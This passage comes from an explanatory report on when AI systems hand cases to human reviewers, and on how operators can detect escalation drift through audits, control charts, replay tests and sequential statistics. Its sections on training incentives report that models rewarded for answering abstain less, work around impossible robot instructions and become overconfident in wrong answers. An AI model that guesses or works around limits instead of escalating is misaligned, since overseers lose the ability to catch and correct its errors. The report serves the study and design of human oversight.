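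An operator also has to decide what the system does while it waits. An unpaid invoice can usually wait a day, but a car in a junction can't. Several companies told the senator's office that their cars are designed to reach a safe state, typically by pulling over, if they can't reach an assistant in time. In San Francisco, many cars stopped in junctions and traffic lanes instead. Operators should therefore test this fallback with many cases waiting at once.

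### What to record for each escalated case

The operator should record how long a case waited separately from how long a person spent on it, because the two times indicate different problems. Long waits mean the team is too small or the system escalates too much. Very short reviews may mean nobody read the file, although a long review doesn't prove that someone read it well. If the operator also records the length of the queue, it can see how heavy the workload is when decisions start to get worse.

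The record should include exactly what the reviewer saw. In the school bus case, the NTSB had not yet established the cause when it published its preliminary account, and the senator's office asked whether the assistant had received outdated information. Saved, timestamped images would help show whether the assistant misread a clear picture, which would call for better training, or never had one, which would call for a better camera or connection.

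It also matters whether the reviewer saw the system's proposed answer. An operator can hide the proposal in a random sample of cases and compare the results. In another sample, reviewers can give their own answer before they see the proposal. Answering first didn't improve accuracy in the heart-sound experiment, but it showed how often people abandoned a correct answer.

How often reviewers change the proposed decision is easy to record, but it doesn't show whether their changes were right. The shop's staff changed 51 of 150 proposals (34%), and 42 of those changes were right and nine were wrong. Another team could also change 51 but get only 20 right and 31 wrong. Including the 40 exceptions that the system did not escalate, the second team would leave 111 wrong decisions per 1,000 requests, more than the 100 with no review.

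Blind re-review can distinguish the two teams. A second person decides a random sample of the same cases without seeing the system's proposal or the first reviewer's decision. The sample has to include proposals that the first reviewer left unchanged, because these contain all 18 errors that the shop's staff failed to correct. If the two reviewers disagree, a third judgement or a later outcome has to settle the case, as in an audit.

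*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), a commentary on the heart-sound study, recommends testing reviewers more directly by planting known errors among the cases and counting how many they catch. If the shop's staff caught 70 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their correction rate would run from about 60% to 79%. Some of the planted errors should arrive when the queue is long, since hurried reviewers may catch fewer.

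## Why does escalation behaviour drift, and how can drift be detected?

A system that escalates the right cases at launch may not do so a year later. Escalation drifts when different kinds of cases start going to a person, or when it becomes better or worse at picking out exceptions. This can start with a change in the cases, the model, the threshold or the reviewers, often one that nobody decided to make.

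### When the cases change

Hospitals provide the clearest evidence, because they usually learn what happened to the patient. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after launch. The models and their thresholds stayed the same throughout. One of them, System A, predicted which inpatients would need intensive care within 24 hours, and patients above a risk threshold went onto a list for the ward team to review.

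In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme.

| System | Ranking before launch | Ranking after month six | Slope before launch | Slope after month six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration | 82% | 78% | 1.01 | 0.71 |
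| B: sepsis | 80% | 75% | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis from laboratory data | 84% | 82% | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| D: outcomes predicted from scans | 86% | 79% | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Calibration usually failed first. In System A's first six months, ranking fell by only one point, but the calibration slope had already dropped to 0.88. If System A's later slope and intercept describe a single curve, patients with a predicted risk of 2% had a real risk of about 4%, and those with a predicted risk of 50% had a real risk of about 41%. The model would therefore have listed some patients too readily and omitted others too readily. System D had a smaller loss of calibration but a larger loss of ranking, and a new threshold can't repair lost ranking.

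Calibration worsened most when inputs were missing or late, such as when a laboratory result wasn't ready at the time of the prediction. Changes in patients' demographics were only weakly and inconsistently associated with calibration. These associations come from one organisation and don't prove that missing data caused the decline, but they suggest that changes in record-keeping can affect calibration as much as changes in patients.

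Drift can also make a system escalate too much. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the average predicted risk was 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%. A hospital that reviewed every patient above a fixed predicted risk would have reviewed more and more patients as surgery became safer. Outside medicine, Upstart's trouble with loans made in 2023 shows that a change in the economy can have a similar effect.

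How to correct drift depends on what has changed. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of Polish intensive care records from 2010 to 2020, distinguishes level drift, where predictions are all too high or all too low, from structural drift, where the importance of individual risk factors changes. Adjusting the baseline risk corrects level drift, but structural drift requires refitting the model. Many risk factors in the Polish data had changed in importance, yet the model as a whole showed only level drift because the changes partly cancelled out.

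Frequent retraining can help too. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated retraining with records from a children's emergency department and found an average calibration error of 3.1% with weekly retraining and 5.2% with none. But each retraining produces a new model, which may need a different threshold.

### When the model changes and the threshold doesn't

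If a new model's stated confidence is higher than the old one's on the same doubtful requests, fewer of them will be escalated under an unchanged threshold. The new model may still be more accurate overall, so a test of accuracy alone could miss the problem.

Language models that decide for themselves when to ask also differ widely in their implicit thresholds, as the tests of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini showed. Rewriting the instructions can change how readily the same model asks. A before-and-after audit of a live queue would be stronger evidence than these test results, but they are reason enough to recheck the threshold after any change to the model or prompt, including updates that a supplier makes without asking the customer.

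### Training that rewards an answer

Newer models might become less willing to escalate because of how developers train them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary grading encourages guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so abstaining is never the best choice. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

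They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 75%, the formula gives a penalty of three points. This is the shop's cost rule in another form, because a right decision saves the shop the $5 human review and a wrong one costs it $15 more than the review would have.

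Some experiments fit this explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the Tülu 3 family of models after each stage of training. Early stages, in which the model learned from example answers and people's preferences, mostly increased its recall on questions it should have declined. The last stage rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, and recall fell. In a separate test, giving one reasoning model more time to think improved its accuracy, but its rate of abstention stayed the same or declined. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that their best-known figure, a 24% loss of abstention from reasoning training, rests on only two pairs of models, so it is weaker evidence than it looks.

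Newer models show similar gaps. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gave 17 models pairs of similar tasks, one to carry out and one to decline. On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out and 59.1% of those they should decline. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested instructions for robots, models in the GPT 5.4 family abstained less when they reasoned more, possibly because they were finding workarounds for impossible instructions. Neither result shows that rewards for completed answers caused the gap, since recognising an impossible task may be harder than completing a possible one.

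Different rewards can reverse the effect. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) rewarded a small model for declining unanswerable questions and explaining what was missing. The model improved at both and stayed strong on answerable questions. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) instead rewards a model for being accurate and for stating its confidence correctly. The paper warns that a simple reward for "I don't know" can stop a model from attempting hard questions and learning from them. The large rise in HiL-Bench scores during 2026 also shows that newer models don't have to be worse at asking for help. An operator can't predict from a model's accuracy or release date whether it will escalate more or less than the one it replaces.

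### Pressure to escalate less

Escalation behaviour may drift because reviewers cannot keep up. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. An office short of staff can reduce escalations less visibly by lowering the threshold. Automation targets create a similar incentive, because a lower threshold raises the automation rate the same day. Operators plausibly give in to this incentive, but proving it would take records of when they changed their thresholds and why.

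One-sided feedback can have the same effect even if nobody sets a target. Reviewers can complain about unnecessary escalations but not about exceptions they never see, so an operator who adjusts the threshold in response to complaints will keep moving it toward fewer escalations.

A small simulation of the online shop's 1,000 weekly requests shows how this works. In it, the system's confidence is perfectly calibrated, reviewers make no mistakes, and the 150 escalated requests are spread evenly between 45% and 75% confidence. The escalated requests then contain 60 exceptions, as before, and the other 850 contain 40. After each round, staff report the share of escalations that were unnecessary, and if it is above 40%, the operator lowers the threshold by five points. Each review costs $5, and each missed exception costs $20.

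| Round | Threshold | Escalated | Unnecessary | Precision | Recall | Missed exceptions | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 75% | 150 | 90 | 40% | 60% | 40 | $1,550 |
| 1 | 70% | 125 | 72 | 43% | 53% | 47 | $1,563 |
| 2 | 65% | 100 | 55 | 45% | 45% | 55 | $1,600 |
| 3 | 60% | 75 | 39 | 48% | 36% | 64 | $1,663 |
| 4 | 55% | 50 | 25 | 50% | 25% | 75 | $1,750 |
| 5 | 50% | 25 | 12 | 53% | 13% | 87 | $1,863 |

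The measures the operator can see all improve: staff review fewer requests, a larger share of those requests are exceptions, and the automation rate rises from 85% to 97.5%. But missed exceptions more than double. If customers complain about one in ten misses, complaints rise from four a week to about nine, an increase that is easy to overlook.

A sixth round would end escalation altogether. The system is right nearly half the time even on the requests it is least confident about, so no threshold can bring the share of unnecessary escalations below 40%. The operator's target was wrong from the start. At the shop's costs, escalating the requests in any narrow band of confidence doesn't waste money as long as no more than 75% of those escalations are unnecessary.

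Real operators are less mechanical than this, and some would stop after a round or two. Operators can detect the problem by continuing to send human reviewers a random sample of the requests that each change newly automates. After round 2, for instance, 30% of the requests between 65% and 75% confidence are exceptions, which is enough to justify reviewing them. Distinguishing 30% from 25% takes several weeks of cases, but the early changes also do little harm. Utah's first phase avoided the problem because physicians checked the renewals that Doctronic's system recommended as well as the cases it escalated.

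*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of sampling into the deferral rule. The method gets feedback only on the option it chose, so it sometimes picks an option at random and gives those results extra weight. It also assumes that the system later receives feedback on whether its own decision was right, which the shop usually doesn't have.

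### When reviewers tire or lose practice

Escalation becomes less useful when human reviewers get worse, which can happen within hours even if the software stays the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop in which 197 radiologists correctly passed 82.74% of healthy mammograms in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues adapted learning to defer to account for how far into a session the reviewer is and whether the reviewer's recent answers were right. They tested it on image labelling, using the accuracy records of three real annotators to simulate how a reviewer changes. The combined accuracy of system and reviewer was 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary learning to defer. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

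Most of the benefit came from knowing how reviewers' performance usually changes over time. Removing the feedback on recent answers made results worse by at most 0.36 points, so an operator whose reviewers reliably get worse before lunch might get much of the benefit from a timetable. Feedback mattered more when a reviewer departed from the usual pattern. But the system sees a reviewer's answers only on the cases it escalates, so if it rarely escalates to a tired reviewer, it may not detect that they have recovered. The tests relied mostly on simulated reviewers, and in the chest X-ray test the researchers deliberately exaggerated the fatigue.

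Loss of skill would be slower and harder to reverse. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the main evidence for it, a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four centres in Poland introduced AI that points out possible growths during the examination. In the three months before, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648.

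Recall can't be calculated from these percentages because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas. If 40% had them in both periods, the doctors' recall fell from 71% to 56%. That would matter a great deal for escalation, since a system that hands over a difficult case without a suggestion relies on the doctor's unaided skill.

The study can't establish that AI caused the fall. The review lists changes in patients, seasonal variation and longer trends as other possible explanations, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for several factors. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone. According to The Hospitalist, the centres randomly assigned later colonoscopies to be done with or without AI. That doesn't make those patients comparable with the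 ones who came before the AI arrived.

The same article says that the fall was larger at centres with higher starting rates. The researchers saw this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable. Chance would also produce this pattern, because a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do less well in the next three. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a report on a Norwegian trial, says there is still little evidence on whether doctors who use AI improve or lose skill over time. Other researchers have reported steady detection with no sign of deskilling, but agree that larger and longer studies are needed.

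People can also stop checking without losing any skill. Experienced users of Claude Code, for example, let it act without manual approval about twice as often as new users did. Every few months, an operator can test reviewers on some cases with known answers and no AI suggestion. The cases should be new each time, since reviewers may remember the old ones, but equally difficult.

### When decisions become training data

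Many companies retrain a system on their staff's decisions, which can teach it to repeat reviewers' mistakes. In the earlier shop example, staff corrected 42 of the system's 100 wrong decisions. If the shop treats every final decision as the right answer, the training data will contain 42 corrections and 58 wrong decisions labelled as right. It will also contain nine decisions that staff changed from right to wrong.

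A model trained on these data may repeat the 58 errors more confidently and so escalate fewer similar cases. If staff then see fewer such cases, they will make fewer corrections for the next round of training. Reviewers' preferences can also enter the data. At T-Tech, more than a third of staff rejections reflected a personal preference or an optional step.

This mechanism is plausible, but its strength depends on how the company selects and weights its training data. The operator can weaken it by training on independently checked decisions where possible, and by leaving out auto-handled cases that nobody has checked. The operator should also keep some audited cases out of training. Otherwise, a later test on them may only show that the model has memorised the answers.

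### What the escalation rate can and can't show

A control chart plots a measure over time, with limits that chance alone would rarely cross. The usual limits are three standard errors above and below the normal value. For a share of cases, that is:

normal share ± 3 × √(normal share × (1 − normal share) / number of cases)

With 1,000 requests a week and a normal escalation rate of 15%, the shop's limits are 11.6% and 18.4%. The rate can stay at 15% even when escalation behaviour has drifted. For example, a new model could accept photographs of damaged goods too easily but become more cautious about everything else, and the two changes could cancel out in the overall rate.

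| Type of request | Requests | Normal escalation rate | Limits | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged goods | 200 | 30% | 20.3% to 39.7% | 15% |
| Everything else | 800 | 11.25% | 7.9% to 14.6% | 15% |
| All requests | 1,000 | 15% | 11.6% to 18.4% | 15% |

The total hasn't moved, but both separate charts show a change that would almost never happen by chance. If 60 of the damaged-goods requests need a person, the system now misses at least half of them. Separate charts also produce more false alarms. An operator who watches 20 types of case every week should expect about three a year from chance alone, and more if the work is seasonal.

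An escalation rate can rise even when the system is working properly. Wong and colleagues counted sepsis alerts at 24 US hospitals around the time of their first COVID-19 cases. Between three weeks before and three weeks after, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were gone. With the same number of alerts, the drop in patients alone would have raised the rate to about 14%. The rest of the rise came from a 43% increase in alerts, which is what a working system should produce when the remaining patients are sicker. The study didn't measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been wrong, and even correct alerts can be too many for nurses to handle.

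A chart can therefore show an operator that something has changed and roughly where, but people have to look at the cases to find out whether the change is good or bad. Charts of precision, waiting times and the share of proposals that reviewers change are useful for the same reason.

### Replaying the same cases

The quickest way to test a new model or prompt is to run it on a fixed set of old cases with known answers and compare its decisions with the previous version's. Because the cases are identical, any difference comes from the system.

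Suppose the shop keeps 200 past exceptions, including ones that audits and complaints revealed. The old version escalates 160 of them and the new version 150. Comparing the versions case by case shows that the new one missed 12 exceptions that the old one escalated, and escalated only two that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. Had the results come from two separate samples of 200, a gap of ten could easily be chance.

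The replay set should also include ordinary cases, to reveal a version that escalates too much. The operator has to save the information that was available when each case was first handled, because a customer's record may have changed since. Language models can give different answers to the same case, so running the old version twice helps show how many decisions change by chance. If a supplier can update the model without notice, the operator should repeat the replay on a schedule.

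A replay can't detect a new kind of case, and it provides no information about the reviewers. Adding recent audited cases keeps the replay set current, but the operator should also keep a core of unchanged cases so that results remain comparable from year to year.

### How long an audit takes to detect drift

Continuing random audits can detect a rise in missed exceptions whatever the cause, but they are slow when misses are rare. Suppose 0.5% of auto-handled cases used to be missed exceptions and the rate has doubled to 1%. The operator wants an 80% chance of detecting the change and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. If p₁ and p₂ are the old and new miss rates, the approximate number of audited cases needed in each period is:

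7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

This gives about 4,700 cases before the change and 4,700 after it. At 100 audits a week and $5 per review, each period takes 47 weeks and costs $23,500. Larger changes are much easier to detect.

| Miss rate rises from 0.5% to | Audited cases per period | Weeks at 100 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75% | about 15,600 | 156 |
| 1% | about 4,700 | 47 |
| 2% | about 860 | 9 |
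| 5% | about 200 | 2 |

An operator with a long audit history may already know the old miss rate precisely. It then needs only about 2,000 new cases to detect a doubling, which takes 20 weeks at 100 audits a week. To detect a doubling sooner, it can audit 500 cases a week for a while after each change and then return to 100. Sampling more heavily where misses are likely further reduces the number of cases needed.

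Waiting 20 weeks to look at the results would be foolish, but looking every week with an ordinary test raises the chance of a false alarm. For a test with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate, ten equally spaced looks at the growing data raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%.

Sequential tests limit the chance of a false alarm even when the operator checks the results repeatedly. To test whether the miss rate is above 0.5%, the operator can start a score at 1. Each missed exception doubles the score, because a miss is twice as likely at a 1% rate as at 0.5%. Each clean case multiplies it by about 0.995, which is 99% divided by 99.5%. If the true rate is still 0.5% or lower, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

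If the rate has doubled to 1%, the score reaches 20 after about 1,700 cases on average, or 17 weeks. If the rate has risen to 2%, it takes about 370 cases, or less than four weeks. These averages assume the rate was already high when the test began. After a long quiet period, the score may have fallen so low that a new problem takes much longer to detect. A common solution is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The operator then detects new problems sooner but has to accept an occasional false alarm over the years.

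### Warnings that don't need the right answers

An operator can also estimate the number of errors without checking any cases. If the system's confidence is calibrated and averages 95.3% across 850 auto-handled requests, about 40 of them should be wrong. If average confidence falls to 93%, the operator knows the same day that there may be a problem.

The method fails when the system is confidently wrong. Suppose a supplier introduces a new returns form, and the system misreads it on 50 requests with 99% confidence each time. The method would estimate half an error across those requests, when there were actually 50. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that training language models on verifiable rewards makes them too confident in their wrong answers, which makes this failure more likely. The paper also proposes a way to train accuracy and calibration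 separately. Comparing the system with a second model may reveal some confident errors, but not those that both models make.

Staff can treat missing and late inputs as a warning that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. In Kopanitsa's study, these problems appeared before or alongside the loss of calibration. Staff could see them as soon as the system made a prediction, whereas the outcomes that would confirm an error took up to eight weeks to arrive for System C. For the shop, useful signs might include more blank order numbers, a new type of form or a sudden change in the average refund.

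None of these signs shows how many exceptions the system has missed, but an operator can act without waiting for proof. It can go back to the previous version, send the affected type of case to people, or raise the threshold for a few weeks while it audits more cases. If the shop sent all damaged-goods requests to people, reviewing the 170 a week that the system now keeps would cost $850. That would be worth paying permanently only if more than a quarter of them were exceptions, but one week of review would show how many the system was missing.
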